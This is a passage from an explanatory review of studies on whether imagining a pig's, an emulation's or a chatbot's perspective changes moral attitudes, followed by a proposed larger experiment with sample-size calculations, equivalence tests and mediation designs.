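If the hint is that pigs don't have empathy, the two fractions swap and the answer is about 43 per cent. Someone who moves only to 65 per cent after the favourable hint, or drops to 20 per cent after the unfavourable one, has been too sceptical about pigs.

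Meat eaters fell short of the correct answer by 0.10 standard deviations when the hint favoured a pig's mind, and overshot it by 0.20 when the hint was unfavourable. Distrust of favourable hints doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because people in a follow-up study judged these hints accurate more often than unfavourable ones (74 per cent against 66 per cent) and still adjusted their answers too little in response.

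This bias doesn't seem to be a way for meat eaters to excuse themselves, since 400 people who ate no meat showed much the same bias. That explanation also predicts a weaker bias for dogs, but a study using statements based on research about pigs and dogs found no difference between the two species. The bias did shrink when the target was human. In the last study, participants read about "trablans", an unfamiliar group living on an island, whom the researchers described either as surprisingly intelligent animals or as surprisingly unintelligent humans. Participants were more sceptical about the minds of the animals than those of the humans.

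The bias therefore looks like a general habit of underrating animals rather than a defence that people raise when their diet is at stake. The strongest evidence for a defence is that, at baseline, meat eaters credited pigs with less mind than vegetarians and vegans did, and people credited pigs with less mind than dogs. Self-interest could explain this, but people who already think highly of pigs may also be more likely to stop eating them.

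It is also unclear how much such beliefs matter here. Leach and colleagues found almost no correlation between how people updated their beliefs and how wrong they thought it was to harm pigs (−0.02 for meat eaters and −0.07 for the others). A general reluctance to credit pigs with minds would affect all three groups in the pig experiment, since they all read the same article. It could explain why perspective takers did no better only if perspective taking itself made people more defensive, which none of these studies tested.

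People seldom say that animals have no feelings. For *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults from 33 communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings, and whether these are like those of humans. Nearly all the adults said that animals have both. The estimated probability that an adult said animals' thoughts differ from ours was 57 per cent in rural communities and 80 per cent in urban ones. Opinion was much more divided on whether animals' feelings differ too.

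Children also tended to deny that animals have humanlike thoughts, and this hardly changed between the ages of 4 and 17. A belief that appears so early and in so many places is more likely to be a standing assumption about animals than a reaction to guilt, although Neldner and colleagues leave open whether children are born with it or learn it. The questions were about "animals" in general, the adult samples were small, and no one was interviewed in the United States, where Ladak and colleagues recruited their participants. Nobody in the study had to imagine an animal suffering, so it describes people's ordinary beliefs without showing how they would respond if they had to.

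The emulation experiment gives another reason to doubt that defensiveness explains the result. Meat eaters have something to lose by caring about pigs, but nobody's daily habits depend on exploiting emulations. If defensiveness were the main obstacle, perspective taking should have worked better for emulations, but if anything it worked worse. However, an emulation's mind is easy to dismiss, so people might dismiss it even with only a weak motive.

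### The exercise may change feelings but not beliefs

Imagining a pig's perspective for a few minutes may make people feel sympathy for it without changing what they think humans owe pigs. Caviola and Capraro found that people can like animals and still rank them below humans. If so, the instruction to take an animal's perspective should affect feelings most, moral attitudes less, and general principles least.

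Perspective taking seems to change feelings without changing beliefs mainly when the comparison is with the objective group, who had been trying not to feel anything. The gap between these two groups was large for feelings and close to zero for attitudes. When perspective takers were compared with the uninstructed group, the effects on feelings were barely larger than those on attitudes, and the effect on speciesism was no smaller than the effect on concern for farmed animals.

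Two studies suggest that caring about animals has separable parts. *Affective and Cognitive Animal Empathy* (2026) reports that people who tend to share animals' emotions were particularly likely to avoid meat such as chicken, while understanding animals' minds was a relatively stronger predictor of how wide a range of animals they felt obligations toward. If the instruction mainly made people share the pig's feelings, it might affect what they eat more than what they say about moral status. In the video experiment that Faunalytics describes, diets changed substantially and speciesist attitudes only slightly, which fits this explanation. However, the first study is correlational, and the second didn't isolate the effect of an instruction to imagine.

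Beliefs about animals may not be very settled. People's speciesism scores are stable when nobody tries to change them, but Caviola and Capraro shifted them with a short prompt to rely on emotion or reason. *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reported an even larger change from a short writing task. In its third study, 109 Canadian students each wrote an essay on how animals are similar to humans, how humans are similar to animals, or how telephones are similar to computers.

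The students who compared animals to humans had an average speciesism score of 2.15 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for those who wrote about telephones, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They also felt a moral obligation to more of the animals on a list (14.6 versus 10.9). Students who compared humans to animals had about the same scores as those who wrote about telephones.

Bastian and colleagues argue that the direction of the comparison matters because people know more about humans than about animals. Comparing animals to humans leads people to notice the qualities they share, such as the capacity to feel pain, while comparing humans to animals leads them to notice what humans have and animals lack. In two earlier studies, people who compared animals to humans also saw a cow or sheep as more capable of sensation, which statistically accounted for part of their wider moral concern.

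A difference of 0.74 from one essay is suspiciously large. Each group had only 34 to 40 students, so the interval is wide, from about 0.27 to 1.21. Students who had just explained how similar animals are to humans could also probably guess the purpose of the questions that followed. The study used a different scale from Ladak and colleagues, made up of 20 statements about practices such as raising cattle for food and keeping animals in zoos. Even so, the result suggests that a brief exercise can change what people say about the moral standing of animals.

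It may matter that the essay made students produce reasons. Instructions to imagine a pig's feelings give people no argument, so they have to work out for themselves what the experience implies about pigs in general. A weaker version of the explanation is therefore more plausible, in which other brief exercises can change beliefs about moral status but imagining is a poor way to do it. The pig experiment can't confirm even this, because its estimated effects relative to no instructions are as large as the average effect for human targets.

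### Which explanations can be true together

Low power is compatible with all the other explanations. The experiments could have missed a real effect that was also reduced because the article was emotionally moving or because some readers were defensive. Distance can be combined with these explanations too, since it mainly applies to the emulation and the result for the pig still needs a separate explanation.

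Some of the explanations conflict. If the article improved everyone's attitudes, or if detached readers reasoned their way to concern, then attitudes can change within minutes, which contradicts the explanation that they are too settled for a brief exercise to affect. The explanations could be reconciled if concern for pigs changes easily and speciesism doesn't. But then the differences between groups should be smallest on speciesism, and the largest difference between any two groups was on that measure.

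Defensiveness can lower concern while a moving article raises it. This explanation is almost impossible to refute with the present data, because it fits an increase, a decrease or no change in concern.

Several pairs of explanations predict the same results in these experiments:

- A small true effect and no effect both fit every interval.
- An article that moved all the groups equally and one that moved none of them would produce the same differences between groups.
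- A benefit of objectivity and the influence of participants' existing concern would both produce a positive direct effect.
- A target too distant to imagine and a scenario too implausible to take seriously would both weaken the instruction for emulations.

For the pig, the simplest explanation is that the instruction had a modest effect, perhaps about as large as for human groups, and that the experiment was too small to detect it. The estimates relative to no instructions are what one would expect in that case, so no further psychological explanation is needed. The result for the emulation is harder to explain. Its moral concern score shows no sign of improvement, which could be due to distance or disbelief, but also to chance in a sample of this size.

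## Designing a test that could tell the explanations apart

An experiment that could tell these explanations apart would need about 10,800 people, roughly forty times as many as took part in either experiment by Ladak and colleagues. Each person would read about one of six targets under one of four conditions, which makes 24 groups of about 450. The experiment has to be this large because it would test whether the exercise works less well for animals and machines than for humans, which is much harder to show than whether it works at all.

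### How many people one comparison needs

Take the simplest comparison, between people who imagine a pig's feelings and people who get no instructions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardised effect of size d, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for that to happen 80 per cent of the time. If d is 0.19, the average for human groups, n is about 435. If d is half that, n is four times as large, about 1,740.

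A non-significant result from such a study still wouldn't show that the instruction has no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test can support a claim of this kind. Researchers decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter, say anything between −0.10 and 0.10, and run two one-sided tests, one against each bound. If the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds, both tests succeed, and the researchers can conclude that any effect is negligible, though not that it is exactly zero. For moral concern about emulations, the 90 per cent interval for the difference from the group given no instructions runs from about −0.30 to 0.19. This extends past both bounds, so the result is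 inconclusive.

Lakens calculates that a study needs about 430 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within bounds of ±0.20, and about 1,710 per group for ±0.10. Both figures assume that the true effect is zero. If it were 0.05, a study with 1,710 people per group would establish equivalence within ±0.10 only about 43 per cent of the time.

Choosing the bounds requires a judgement about how large an effect must be to matter. An effect of 0.10 is about half the human average, which seems a reasonable limit for a psychologist testing whether the human finding transfers. A charity that can print an instruction for free might care about smaller effects.

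### What each group reads

The experiment keeps the three conditions that Ladak and colleagues used and adds a fourth, in which participants read an unrelated story of similar length, such as one about renovating a house. Each comparison between conditions helps test a different explanation.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Imagine-other against no instructions | Whether the instruction adds anything to the story |
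| No instructions against unrelated story | Whether the story alone changes attitudes |
| Stay-objective against no instructions | Whether detachment improves attitudes or worsens them |
| Imagine-other against unrelated story | What the story and the instruction achieve together |

If the article improved everyone's attitudes in the earlier experiments, people who read it without instructions should have clearly better attitudes than people who read about the renovation. The perspective-taking instruction should also add least to the stories that have the largest effect on their own.

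### Why humans have to be in the same experiment

The six targets are a prisoner, a dog, a pig, a fish, a household robot and a chatbot. Without the prisoner, researchers could only compare their result for pigs with the published average for humans, and any difference might come from the stories, the participants or the year of the study.

A prisoner is a better choice than, say, an elderly person, because concern for elderly people may already be near the top of the scale. Comparing the dog with the pig gives some evidence about self-interest, since most Americans eat pigs but not dogs, though they also like dogs far more. People also eat fish, but fish are less like us. The robot and the chatbot exist, unlike the emulation.

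*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has already varied the target while keeping the mistreatment similar. Its 201 participants watched videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid. How human the robot looked determined whether people gave it moral consideration. But people can care more about one target than another even if the perspective-taking instruction doesn't work any better for it.

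To test transfer, researchers need the interaction between instruction and target, which is a difference between two differences:

(imagining − no instructions, for the prisoner) − (imagining − no instructions, for the pig).

If this is zero, the instruction works equally well for both, even if people care much more about one of them.

Claiming that the instruction worked for prisoners but not for pigs requires a test of the difference between the two effects. The statistics blog Data Colada lists testing each target separately instead among the common errors in studies of interactions. With 435 people per group, an effect of 0.15 is significant and one of 0.11 is not, but the 0.04 difference could easily be due to chance.

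Detecting the interaction takes a larger sample than detecting the effect for prisoners alone, because the interaction estimate contains the sampling error of four averages instead of two. The table shows how many people it takes to detect the interaction with 80 per cent power if the effect for prisoners is 0.19. Detecting that effect alone takes 870 people in total.

| True effect for pigs | Difference to detect | People per group | Total in four groups |
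|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 870 | 3,480 |
| 30% of the effect for prisoners | 0.13 | 1,770 | 7,090 |
| Half of the effect for prisoners | 0.095 | 3,475 | 13,900 |

The last total is 16 times the original 870. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) reaches the same multiple slightly differently, by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the treatment's average effect. In that case, a study with 80 per cent power for the average effect has 10 per cent power for the interaction, and the interactions that reach significance are on average over three times too large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18 per cent in 159 recent psychology studies.

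The study can use a smaller sample if its main test, named in advance, compares the prisoner with the average of the five nonhuman targets. Averaging reduces the error on the nonhuman side, so detecting a difference of 0.19 takes about 520 people per group instead of 870.

The other is to ask about moral attitudes a week before the experiment, hiding the six targets in a longer list. If these answers correlate at r with the later ones, adjusting for them reduces the required sample to 1 − r² of its former size. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the sample, and 0.5 would cut it by a quarter. A pilot study should estimate the actual correlation. The earlier answers also measure the moral concern people already had, which is the most likely source of bias in the mediation analyses.

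With 450 people per group and a correlation of 0.7, the experiment would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting that an effect of 0.19 for prisoners disappears on average for the nonhuman targets, and about an 80 per cent chance of detecting this for any one of them. If the effect only halves, the chance of detecting the average drop is about 44 per cent. Someone with a smaller budget could test only the prisoner and the pig, under the two conditions in the interaction, which takes 1,800 people.

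The study would need fewer participants if each person read about several targets, but reading about a prisoner in solitary confinement may change how someone then sees a caged pig.

### Several stories for each target

An experiment with one story per target can't distinguish an effect of the target from an effect of the story. Its confidence interval also accounts only for error from sampling participants, not from choosing stories. If the true effect of the instruction varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.10, using a single story adds an error of 0.10, compared with about 0.07 from sampling 435 people per group. Spreading the same people over five stories reduces the error from the stories to about 0.045.

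Five plots could serve all six targets. The individual either spends months alone, loses a companion, loses a freedom it used to have, is tormented by someone for fun, or has an injury or fault that nobody treats. The plots don't match perfectly across targets, because an untreated wound is worse than an unrepaired wheel. Everyone who reads about a given target gets the same stories, so a weak story can't favour one instruction. But a weak robot story could make the instruction look less effective for robots than for pigs, so pilot readers should rate how sad and how believable each version is.

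*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues that five to ten well-chosen stories are often enough, and that researchers should plot the effect for each one as well as the average. One example is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if the wrongdoing was intentional. On average across 20 scenarios, they did, but nearly half the scenarios showed hardly any difference. The largest difference came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself on purpose, where respondents may have favored revealing the secret to get him help. An average can therefore include effects that have nothing to do with the hypothesis.

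### Deciding what the robot and the chatbot are like

Small details about a machine can matter more than the instruction. The best guide to which details matter is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in many randomly assigned features. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 Americans descriptions of two artificial beings side by side and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The study included 11 features, such as how autonomous the being was and what kind of body it had, and each person saw seven of them.

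Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. Every feature had an effect. People were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a being that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" than one that didn't at all, and 22 points more likely if it expressed emotions. Recognising emotions and cooperating with humans each added about 18 points, and a humanlike body added 16 compared with no body. Autonomy, language, complexity and avoiding damage each added between 9 and 12.

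The researchers suggest that people see AI as threatening and give most consideration to machines with good intentions. A story in which users torment a polite chatbot might therefore produce much more concern than one about a rude chatbot. The robot and chatbot stories should either keep these features the same or vary them at random.

The choices in the conjoint study were hypothetical, and because people had to pick one being from each pair, the results show which machines they care about more but not how much they care about any of them. The conjoint method would also be a poor way to study perspective taking, because nobody can seriously imagine the feelings of 26 beings described in a table.

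### What to measure, and when

Ladak and colleagues recommend randomly assigning each person one outcome to rate, so that people can't keep their answers about different groups consistent. A third of the people who read the individual's story would rate that individual, a third its group (farmed pigs, for example) and a third a wider group (all animals). People who read about the renovation would rate one of the two groups, since they have never heard of the individual.

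This leaves 150 people per question in a group of 450, too few to study the spread of concern for one target. Combining the six targets gives 900 people per question under each instruction, which is enough. The test of transfer instead combines the three questions, after standardising each separately.

The attitude questions have to make sense for all six targets, including a prisoner and a chatbot. Pauketat and colleagues averaged six statements about the treatment of AI. The statement that robots and AIs "deserve to be treated with respect" would suit every target, but the one about damaging them without their consent would not.

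Participants should then make a choice involving real money. The researchers could give everyone a dollar and let them donate any part of it to an organisation that helps the target's group. A pig sanctuary is easy to find, but the nearest equivalent for chatbots may be a research group that few people have heard of. Donations can therefore be compared fairly between instructions for the same target, but not between targets. Buonaiuto's average effect on behaviour was 0.09, which takes about 1,940 people per group to detect. The five nonhuman targets together provide 2,250.

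A second survey four weeks later that doesn't mention the first would show whether any change lasts, though some people won't return. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), where a chatbot tried to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, 47 of 53 participants provided follow-up data. Losing 11 per cent does little harm if it happens equally in every group. But if imagining a pig's suffering drives away the people it upset most, the benefit will seem to have faded even if it hasn't. Researchers should therefore check whether the people who return had similar attitudes at the start in each group.

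The whole study would be expensive but feasible. Ladak, Harris and Anthis paid each participant $1.45 for a survey that took about nine minutes. At that rate, three surveys of 10,800 people would cost about $47,000, plus the recruitment site's fees and the donations.

### Changing a mediator instead of measuring it

To learn whether empathic concern really improves attitudes, researchers can randomly assign something that raises or lowers it.

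*Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes a way to do this for emotions, which researchers can't set directly. Within each instruction condition, researchers encourage some people to feel more of the emotion and others to feel less, and leave the rest alone. Imai's example uses autobiographical writing tasks to encourage anxiety in a study of attitudes to immigration. Before people read about the pig, researchers could ask some to write about a time they felt tender toward someone, ask others to write about a time they stayed calm under pressure, and give the rest no writing task. If concern improves attitudes, the first task should increase concern and improve attitudes.

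This works only if the writing affects attitudes only through concern. An essay about a beloved dog would fail this condition, because it might also remind people that animals matter. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that it is hard to meet when the intervention is strong, which is a reason to prefer a subtle one. The result then applies only to people whose feelings the writing can change.

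They also warn against a popular shortcut, in which one experiment shows that the treatment raises the mediator and another shows that the mediator improves the outcome. Suppose the instruction raises concern by 3 points in half of people, but they resent the feeling, and each point worsens their attitude by 1. In the other half, the instruction lowers concern by 1 point, and each point of concern improves their attitude by 3. On average, the instruction raises concern by 1 point and each point improves attitudes by 1, so the two experiments together would suggest that the instruction improves attitudes by raising concern. Yet it worsens everyone's attitude by 3 points through its effect on concern.

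Beliefs are easier to change than feelings, because researchers can provide information. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) studied how a US Supreme Court nominee's race affects support for the nominee. The effect of race shrank when they also told people the nominee's party, which suggests that people had been using race to guess the party.

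The same design could test whether imagining a chatbot's feelings improves attitudes by making people believe that it has feelings. The story would tell half the readers that the chatbot can feel and give the other half no information about this. If imagining improved attitudes by 0.20 without the information and by 0.05 with it, the belief would probably be part of the explanation. The design couldn't show whether imagining creates the belief or just works differently in people who already hold it. Some readers also won't believe what the story tells them, so the researchers should ask readers whether they think the chatbot can feel.

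Both designs test another interaction, so they belong in a separate experiment on one or two targets.

### How to read three possible results

The table shows three invented results comparing the instruction to imagine with no instructions. The 95 per cent intervals are calculated for 450 people per group and a baseline correlation of 0.7, ignoring variation between stories.

| Result | Prisoner | Average of the nonhuman targets | Difference |
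|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.29) | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) |
| B | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.29) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) |
| C | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) |

Result A would mean that the exercise transfers to nonhumans and that the earlier experiments probably missed a real effect because they were too small. The other explanations would then be largely unnecessary. The effect could still be somewhat weaker for nonhumans, since the interval for the difference reaches 0.13.

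Result B, a negligible effect for nonhumans that is clearly smaller than the effect for prisoners, would mean that the effect of perspective taking doesn't transfer, at least on average. The other comparisons would then help to show why. If people told to imagine the chatbot's feelings focused on those feelings no more than uninstructed readers did, the chatbot was probably too distant or too hard to take seriously. If they focused on its feelings and felt more concern, but their attitudes stayed the same, the exercise changed their feelings without changing their beliefs. The average could also hide a benefit for one target. An improvement for the dog but not for the pig or the fish would point to self-interest or to people's fondness for dogs.

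In Result C, perspective taking has no effect even for the prisoner, so there is no human effect that could transfer to animals or machines. It is the easiest result to misread, because it looks like strong evidence that perspective taking fails for animals and machines. If the manipulation check showed that people had followed the instruction, the result would cast doubt on using such instructions in online surveys, whoever the target is.
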